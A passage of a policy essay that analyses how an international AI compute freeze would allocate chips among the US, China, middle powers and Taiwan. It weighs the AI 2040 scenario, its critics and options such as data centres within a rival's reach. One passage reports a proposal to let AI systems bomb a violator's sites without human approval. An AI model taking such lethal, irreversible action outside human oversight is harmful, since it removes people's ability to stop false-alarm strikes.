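After the meeting, Bessent said only that American chip policy would stay as it was. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said in an interview quoted in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He also said that the policy of allowing H200 sales to China had not changed, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest's *เบสเซนต์ เผยสหรัฐ-จีนไม่มีการเจรจาเกี่ยวกับ เจนเซน หวง* (2026). By then, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips this policy allows.

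George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group offers a plausible reason for the silence. He told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that both sides may want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Chip controls are much harder. An incident channel lets the two governments talk about AI without revealing how many chips they have, but national custody begins with a full count.

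### Would China need a deal?

The most detailed argument about Chinese interests concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

In the scenario, the side that is behind would want such a deal. By 2029, the United States has a large lead in both models and compute, and its extra compute keeps widening its lead in models. Chinese leaders accept intrusive inspections because the alternative is to lose power altogether.

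A critic replies in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Chinese leaders may not see their position this way. He puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. He also doubts that AI will necessarily improve fast enough for an eight-month lead to be decisive. Even if it did, Chinese leaders might not realize it in time. China already leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other industries. He thinks a confident, rising country would need a lot of persuading that only one of the most invasive agreements in history could save it.

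One of the scenario's authors conceded much of this, agreeing that the argument that China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the author added that the United States would be keener on a deal if China were catching up, because whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want one. The critic accepted this point.

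That reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because both countries have to want a deal at the same time. If one is clearly falling behind, the other has less reason to stop. Both are more likely to want a deal when neither is sure who is winning, or when both are more afraid of the AI than of each other.

The critic is probably right about how Chinese leaders see their country, but the figures on chips support the paper's argument. China is getting a smaller share of new chips than it has of existing ones, so a freeze would serve it better than the present trend. To accept a freeze, its leaders would have to give that trend more weight than their successes in nearly every other industry. They may also expect Chinese memory and chip production to grow quickly around 2030, which would make waiting look sensible.

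Another part of the exchange suggests that a larger share could be a burden. Under *Plan A*, each country could destroy much of the other's compute, but would lose its own by doing so. The critic points out that China might gain from destroying both if its economy depended less on AI chips than the American economy did. The United States now receives most of the world's new chips, so it would have several times as much to lose. He adds that Chinese leaders might fear a rash American president with the same power. Radar stations can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. Both governments might well prefer plain national custody to a plan with kill switches.

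### Would the United States settle for keeping its chips?

An American government may accept nothing less than national custody, which would not require it to hand over chips or let foreigners hold them. Any rule that moved the same fraction of each country's chips abroad would take the most chips from the United States. A tenth of the American stock is 1.44 million H100-equivalents, compared with 200,000 for China. Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to be acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, and letting each state keep its data centers helps with that.

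So far, though, this case has come from researchers, and President Trump rejects its premise. At the APEC summit, he said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. IANS also quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence.

The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported that in the same sentence Trump opposed "globalist" regulation, not "robust" regulation (*Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, 2026). If that version is right, he was objecting to international control as such, and better custody terms would not win him over. If he said "robust", he might in principle accept a light agreement, but a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is not light. Anadolu also reports that he was proud of America's position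 as world leader in AI.

Opponents such as the National Institute for Public Policy, who think any slowdown favors China, would consider custody poor compensation for a cap. American companies would keep their chips but could no longer use them to train larger models, which is partly why they bought them.

*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* describes divisions within the Trump administration over a different question, how to regulate overseas sales of advanced American chips, especially Nvidia's. Officials who want more sales and those who want fewer could both think they are protecting the American lead. The January rule on H200 sales, for instance, let China buy chips but was meant to keep China's computing power below America's.

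*AI 2040* suggests that American interest in a freeze could change if China caught up. US officials would then be comparing a freeze at 72% of the world's compute with a future in which the US had a smaller share. Current evidence suggests they now expect a larger one. They would also have to trust China's declaration of its chips, even though outside estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

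### Countries that would have to rent

Under a freeze, most other countries would have too few chips to meet their own demand, so they would have to rent capacity abroad, mostly from American companies.

A tenant can lose access without doing anything wrong. Brazil and Malaysia, for instance, came under the November licensing rule because American officials think chips sent there could end up in China. A country like these could keep every promise in an AI treaty and still run short of compute because two larger countries distrust each other.

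Renting would also expose a country's data. *Plan A* would let governments monitor AI use by tapping data center cables, and the critic warns that they could then read almost anything people asked an AI. By his account, the plan would let only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide run with a full guarantee that nobody stores users' questions. That is 0.5% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. A Brazilian ministry that rented chips in Texas would have to trust the American government as well as the cloud company.

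Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, expressed the general worry at Davos in January 2026, when he said that countries such as his should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). A commenter on the *AI 2040* critique sees little chance that a deal between great powers would protect anyone else. He argues that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that keeps power with the governments carrying it out, and that those governments would choose the second plan.

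Adding seats to the MIRI draft's Executive Council might help satisfy middle powers, but China would have reason to resist and could trust the Council less. Several of the countries with the strongest claims, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are American allies and could help outvote China. The *AI 2040* critic also doubts that the United States or China would give other countries the deciding vote.

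### What could middle powers do together?

Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere have proposed that middle powers develop advanced AI together, since few of them could do it alone. In theory, they have enough chips. Countries other than the United States and China have roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, about the same as China, even excluding the chips there that American companies seem to own. But those chips are spread over dozens of countries with different laws and suppliers.

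A training cap would remove much of the reason for a joint project. Under the MIRI draft, a country with 1,000 H100s could train the largest permitted model by itself. Pooling would still help countries share spare capacity, buy chips in bulk and negotiate as a group. Pooling makes most sense as a response to an open race, or as insurance in case a treaty fails.

Some middle powers also control things that the United States and China need. ASML, which makes lithography machines, is Dutch, and two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. A memory embargo would probably hurt sooner than an equipment embargo, because chip factories can keep using the machines they have. Stockpiles could delay the effect, though, and Chinese companies have relied partly on theirs for about two years.

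These countries could not use such power freely. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defense. The MIRI draft would also require American and Chinese consent before the Netherlands could sell a lithography machine to anyone, so the Netherlands could still refuse a sale but could no longer reward a friendly buyer on its own.

Middle powers would lose much of their bargaining power once a freeze began. Most of the world's AI chips are fairly new, so few would need replacing in the first three years, and the United States and China could manage for some time without new memory or lithography machines. Middle powers that wanted guaranteed capacity or a seat on the Council would therefore need written commitments before they agreed to the freeze. Gulf states that hope to trade energy for chips have the same problem, since their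 spare electricity is most valuable while companies are looking for places to build.

Countries that host American data centers could also refuse to let inspectors in. If American companies own at least 8% of the world's compute in other countries, they have at least 1.6 million H100-equivalents there, four-fifths as much as China's whole stock. China could hardly sign an agreement that left those chips uninspected. Even a coalition that left out many countries would need the ones that host large American data centers. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could ask for something in return for admitting inspectors, though American companies might respond by moving the chips home.

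### Taiwan

Taiwan matters far more as the main manufacturer of AI chips than as an owner of compute, so a limit on the world total would hurt it even if every country's share stayed the same. If the total had stopped at 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and chips lasted five years, factories would need to make an average of 4 million a year to replace old chips. If the total instead grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would make 30 million that year. TSMC could use some of the idle capacity for phone and computer chips, but it would lose a lot of its most profitable business.

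Taiwan's legal status would also cause trouble. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, so it could object to a register that listed Taiwanese data centers separately. It might even claim that they counted toward its own total.

Before the treaty took effect, negotiators would have to settle the details of the nuclear-style inspections that Scher and colleagues suggest for Taiwan. Otherwise the draft's ban on unmonitored production might stop most of the world's supply of new chips. The United States would lose far more new chips than China, which already gets few from TSMC. China could exploit this by delaying agreement on inspectors. Taiwan would be reluctant to let Chinese officials into factories whose methods Chinese companies have spent years trying to match.

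The summit in Shenzhen did little to reassure Taiwan. Xinhua reported that Xi told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Its report does not mention chipmaking. Many Taiwanese hope that the world's dependence on their factories gives other countries a reason to protect the island. A long freeze, on which Taiwan would have no vote, would weaken that reason by reducing demand for new chips.

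### Would a different ratio satisfy anyone?

We can test whether an objection is really about today's shares by imagining that the objector had a larger share and nothing else changed. If China had 20% of the world's compute instead of 10%, but still received only 5% of new chips while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to 6% after three years. Access to new chips and chipmaking equipment would help China more than a larger starting share, and its officials ask for that access.

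A larger share would help middle powers more, since they would have to rent less. But Washington could still cut off their next shipment, and they would still have no vote on the Council. The Polish government's anger at being placed in the "second basket" in 2025 shows that a country can resent its rank even when it isn't short of chips. Taiwan's objections would remain even if it had ten times as many data centers, because they concern recognition, security and the sale of new chips.

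American officials have the strongest interest in the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, since their export rules are meant to keep China behind. But a ratio more favorable to the United States wouldn't win over opponents of a training cap, because American companies couldn't train the models the cap forbids even if they had 90% of the world's chips.

China might also come to resent the ratio if a treaty stated it openly. Japanese officers who opposed the naval limits of 1922 had a number to campaign against. The MIRI draft assigns no shares, but its inspectors would know the exact ratio soon after the 120-day deadline for declaring chips, and somebody would probably leak it.

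## How could shares change while inspection continues?

Inspectors would soon know the exact ratio of American to Chinese compute, so negotiators could agree in advance on how it should change. Counting chips in a Chinese data center is much the same work whether the treaty allows China 2 million H100-equivalents or 6 million.

Some options steer new chips toward countries that have few. Others leave chips with their owners but change who may use them, or move them to a place where a rival could seize or destroy them.

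| Option | What it changes | Extra work for inspectors | Who would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings that converge | How many chips each country may host | Searching harder for hidden chips | The United States |
| New chips go mainly to countries with few | Location of new chips, and usually ownership | Following each chip from factory to data center | The United States and its cloud companies |
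| Scheduled review of shares | Nothing by itself | None | Whoever would lose if the review failed |
| Guaranteed access to facilities abroad | Use | Checking that hosts deliver the promised capacity | Cloud companies and American export-control officials |
| Chips in return for regulation | Who may buy new chips | Judging each country's regulator | Opponents of chip sales to China |
| Data centers within a rival's reach | Location and the power to seize or destroy | Detecting violations within hours | Owners, armed forces and perhaps the hosts |
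| Pooled international control | Ownership, use and custody | Searching for chips outside the pool | Countries with the most chips |

### Ceilings that converge

Each country's ceiling could start at its present holdings and move every year toward an agreed target. In the 1990s, climate campaigners proposed a similar scheme, "contraction and convergence", to move countries toward equal carbon emissions per person, but no climate treaty has adopted it.

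Suppose the world total stays at 20 million H100-equivalents. Over ten years, the American ceiling falls from 14.4 million to 8 million, China's rises from 2 million to 5 million, and the combined ceiling of all other countries rises from 3.6 million to 7 million. The American ceiling would fall by 640,000 a year. If a fifth of American chips wore out each year, the United States would lose almost 2.9 million in the first year, and it could comply by leaving fewer than a quarter of those unreplaced, without scrapping or shipping any working chips. But because today's chips are young, fewer than 300,000 American ones would wear out in the first year, so the ceiling would have to fall slowly at first.

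Choosing the target shares would be harder. Equal compute per person would leave the United States with about 4% of the total, and no American government would sign an agreement to that. Shares in proportion to GDP would give it about a quarter and raise China's share, but would do little for most of Africa.

Negotiators could also raise the low ceilings without lowering the American one, which would be much easier for Washington to accept. In the example, the world total would then grow by about a third, to 26.4 million. The extra chips would make shares somewhat more equal, but they would also reduce safety by shortening breakout times.

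Any ceiling gives a country a reason to hide chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that American and Chinese investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be 300,000 H100-equivalents. That equals only 2% of the American stock, but it would equal 15% of China's if all of those chips were in China.

### Dividing the replacements

A treaty could instead fix the world total and decide who gets each year's replacements. Suppose the total is 20 million H100-equivalents and the oldest fifth, 4 million, wears out each year. China starts with 2 million, loses 400,000 a year and receives 30% of the replacements, or 1.2 million. After one year it has 2.8 million, which is 14% of the total. After five years it has 6 million, or 30%. If all other countries together keep their 18%, the American share falls over those five years from 72% to 52%,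 or from about seven times China's share to 1.7 times.

This assumes that only old chips wear out. If a fifth of each country's chips failed every year, regardless of age, China would lose some of its new chips too and would have about 23% after five years.

China's share would also rise less smoothly than in the example. If the chips were as young as today's, its share would be only about 13% after three years and 18% after four, then jump to 30% in the fifth. Retiring American chips early would bring the change forward, but their owners would want compensation.

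China's own factories might be able to fill much of this quota, so the main American concession would be to buy fewer chips, 2.08 million a year instead of 2.88 million. At 2025 H100 prices, the difference is $25 billion a year.

An allocation based on declared holdings would reward cheating, because a country could get more new chips by hiding its old ones. Population or GDP would be a safer basis. The allocating body would also need considerable power over trade, like the power the US government claimed in its 2025 diffusion rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called that rule sweeping and interventionist. A treaty body could use similar powers to help the countries that the American rule held back.

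### Would Washington accept a shrinking lead?

*AI 2040* shows how far shares could move if total compute kept growing. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of compute before the deal, China has 8% and everyone else has 12%. By 2040 the split is 35%, 20% and 45%, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organization Forethought. The American advantage over China would thus fall from tenfold to less than twofold. World compute grows roughly 10,000-fold over the same period, so the United States could lose more than half its share and still have thousands of times as much compute as before.

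Forethought worries about this convergence because, if the deal broke down, China would restart the race with nearly as much compute as the United States, access to the same algorithms and an industrial advantage. Forethought would like versions of the plan that better preserve the present balance, but still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI much more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance.

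Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks there may be no terms that both sides would accept. The concessions that would attract China, such as time to catch up, are the most likely to put off Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. His objection applies to any plan for convergence, but a slow schedule might weaken it. Raising China's share from 10% to 14% is a much smaller concession than raising it to 30%, and negotiators could make each further increase depend on a clean inspection record.

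### What if a review fails?

Governments that can't agree on a final target could schedule a review of shares. Under the MIRI draft, a review would probably change nothing, because either the United States or China could block an amendment.

What happens to the ceilings when countries disagree matters more than how often they meet. Delay favors the United States if ceilings stay fixed until everyone agrees to change them, but it favors China and other countries with rising ceilings if the changes continue until everyone agrees to stop them. The United States would surely resist an automatic rise for China, though it might accept one that it could suspend after a serious violation.

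A review in the fourth year, just before the large batch of chips was due for replacement, would let governments decide who gets the new ones. Inspectors would need no new powers, because the register would already show who held which chips.

### A right to use chips elsewhere

A country can also gain compute without hosting more chips. Under guaranteed access, states with large declared facilities would reserve some capacity for other countries and promise not to withdraw it over unrelated disputes. If the United States reserved a tenth of its stock, or 1.44 million H100-equivalents, other countries, excluding China, could use 40% more compute than they host now without building data centers or power stations.

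The chips would stay in the United States, under the same owners. Inspectors who already monitor power and network traffic could check that the reserved chips were running, but they would also need to confirm that the work was the tenant's. A government that rented chips for its tax records or hospitals might not want inspectors to look that closely.

The host could still cut off the tenant's access to computing power. A treaty could penalize that by giving the host fewer new chips, but under the MIRI draft the United States could veto the penalty. A guarantee of access would be stronger if each tenant had capacity in several host countries, or if the host had to deposit money that the tenant would receive after a cutoff.

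American cloud companies would have little reason to reserve chips at a fixed price while demand exceeds supply. American officials would probably offer access to India or Brazil long before they offered it to China, since they have just restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips.

### Chips in return for regulation

The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty was access in return for restraint. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar bargain for chips. Each country would regulate its most advanced AI developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before a very large training run. An International AI Agency would certify countries whose regulation met its standards, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only those countries could import state-of-the-art chips.

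Belfield would begin with a registry and a unique ID for every such chip. He would then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, and later security features on the chips themselves. He thinks this would be easier to enforce than nuclear export rules because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each type of dual-use equipment that the main nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. He still expects building the institutions to take years or decades.

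The agreement would decide who may buy chips, but not how many each country gets. If Nigeria were certified, it could order from Nvidia, but it would still need the money, and Nvidia could sell to a richer customer instead. The agency would also have a mandate to promote access and share benefits, much like the nuclear treaty's promise of help with peaceful technology. The treaty didn't specify how much help countries would get. A chip agreement could improve on this by reserving part of each year's production for certified countries with little compute.

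China would gain a great deal if certification replaced American export controls. But Belfield's agreement relies on those controls, and Washington uses them partly to keep China behind. Certifying a regulator also takes more judgment than counting chips, so a rival could find reasons to refuse. Friedman, otherwise skeptical of grand bargains with China, considers conditional relief from export controls worthwhile. Relief could start with a few chips and inspections, and Washington could reverse it.

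### Data centers within a rival's reach

The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China each to be able to destroy the other's new compute. The introduction to *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with *AI 2040* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the United States would build new data centers in Mongolia and China would build in Canada. If the deal broke down, each could destroy the other's sites without bloodshed, and so without starting a world war. The summary presents kill switches as an alternative or an addition.

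Forethought describes a stricter version in which nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centers in Canada would depend on messages from the United States in the same way. The summary mentions only new data centers, but leaving out existing ones would soon matter little, because the plan lets world compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033.

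Moving a data center abroad changes who can seize it, but it need not change who owns or uses it, so it can leave shares as unequal as they were. If all of today's American chips moved to Mongolia, which borders China, and all of today's Chinese chips moved to Canada, which borders the United States, each country's chips would be close to its rival's forces. Mongolia would have 72% of the world's compute by location, and the United States would have none. But American companies would still own their chips and could use them over a network from California, so the United States would own and use as much compute as before, still several times as much as China.

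Shares of computing power become more equal in *AI 2040* because China and other countries get more of the new chips. A treaty could allocate new chips the same way without sending anything to Mongolia.

The hosts might ask for some of the chips' capacity as rent, which would change shares measured by use. Use of a tenth of the American chips would give Mongolia one H100-equivalent for every 2.4 of its 3.5 million residents, but India would still have to rent capacity from others.

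Companies can also own chips located in another country without a treaty. *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026), a Global Times editorial reprinted by People's Daily Online, discusses an online joke that American companies might have to build data centers in China if they face too many obstacles at home. Such data centers would increase the share of computing power located in China and let Chinese police seize the chips, but Chinese companies would not own any of those chips.

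### What would it cost to move?

The AI Futures Project expects monitoring to be cheap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and says monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. But Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on them has not started or is behind schedule.

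The move itself would cost far more. Today's American AI data centers probably need about 18 gigawatts of power, many times what Mongolia can generate. The Carnegie Endowment estimated that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, delaying 18 gigawatts by a year would cost more than $90 billion.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that investors would welcome a plan to put American data centers in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing. He guesses that the drop in share prices would be 30–50% as large as if governments dismantled the whole chip supply chain.

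American security officials would object too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* sets out a research program on the risks of putting such sites abroad. A site chosen because China can destroy it would be much harder to justify to Congress than other overseas sites.

### Would a rival strike too soon, or not at all?

Friedman thinks the plan could encourage a first strike. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate because some of its weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive an attack. A data center in Mongolia would not survive, so a government that expected to lose its chips, even because of a false alarm, might seize the site or destroy the other side's chips first.

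Forethought mainly fears that nobody would strike when the plan required it. If the United States broke the deal, China might prefer to keep its own data centers and join the race. The economic cost would be certain and immediate, while the danger from the American project might still be in dispute.

The distribution of compute makes this worse. Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach and in the proportions that existed before the deal. Mutual destruction would therefore bring back the old inequality just when the two countries had stopped trusting each other, and China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. China would lose heavily by enforcing the deal, while an American president might be tempted to end it.

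Growth in compute would also leave less time to decide. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. Forethought calculates that an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Forethought suggests keeping each power's forces away from its own foreign data centers, so that it can't defend them. It also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's sites without human approval. Such strikes would address the fear that leaders would hesitate, but they would make Friedman's false alarm far more dangerous. Forethought also proposes adding no compute at first and improving AI slowly through software. Governments could allow more chips later, but would find it very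 hard to destroy chips that earned money. Even with a fixed total, shares could converge as chips were replaced.

The critic of *AI 2040* also objects that the plan has no way to settle disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, the two presidents argue over a risky Chinese training method until China agrees to a ban. A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He still considered openness combined with mutual vulnerability a significant improvement on the present.

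### The hosts are countries too

Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as merely convenient locations. Both could refuse, or demand money, electricity and security guarantees. Mongolia would also have reason to ask what would happen to its people if China bombed a site that supplies much of the world's AI.

Astral Codex Ten offers a partial answer, in which other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. But it calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, which tends to support Friedman's complaint. Canada's long alliance with the United States also makes it an odd place for China to leave its most valuable computers.

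Placing data centers where rivals can destroy them would be harder with more powers involved. Forethought imagines that Europe catches up and has to put some data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European project alone. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centers within Chinese reach, and China and Europe might instead cooperate against the United States.

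### Chips in a common pool

An international organization could own the chips itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a related idea, in which countries move advanced AI development to a joint project and ban it everywhere else. The largest training run the MIRI draft permits needs so few chips that such a project could take over that training and still leave the United States almost all of its present compute for inference.

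A pool would have to be much larger to change shares. Suppose every country gave up a fifth of its chips, for a pool of 4 million H100-equivalents, and each could use the pool in proportion to its population. The United States would contribute 2.88 million and get back the use of about 170,000. Its share by use would fall from 72% to 58%. China's would rise only from 10% to about 11%, because China would contribute chips as well. The combined share of all other countries would rise from 18% to 30%. India and Nigeria would have far more reason than China to support this plan, and the United States would have the most reason to oppose it.

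The pool's data centers would still have to be in some country, which could seize them by force. Spreading them across several countries would limit what any one country could take. Inspectors could easily watch the pool if several governments supplied its staff, but they would still have to search for chips outside it.

*AI 2040* raises the more serious objection that whoever ran a joint project, whether a tiny group or one person, could end up controlling the world's only superintelligences. The head of an international organization could gain that control, as could the head of a company. The scenario therefore spreads advanced AI among many companies and has each country regulate its own companies.

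Belfield thinks a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a large company or a single state. But he proposes a partnership between the United States and its allies, and agreements with adversaries come in the last phase. Until then, the partnership could leave China facing an even larger combined stock of chips.

A pool that offered only inference would be less dangerous than a joint project to build advanced AI, because its managers would have no better models than anyone else. The managers could still decide whose work ran first, so countries that relied on the pool would need a vote on its rules.
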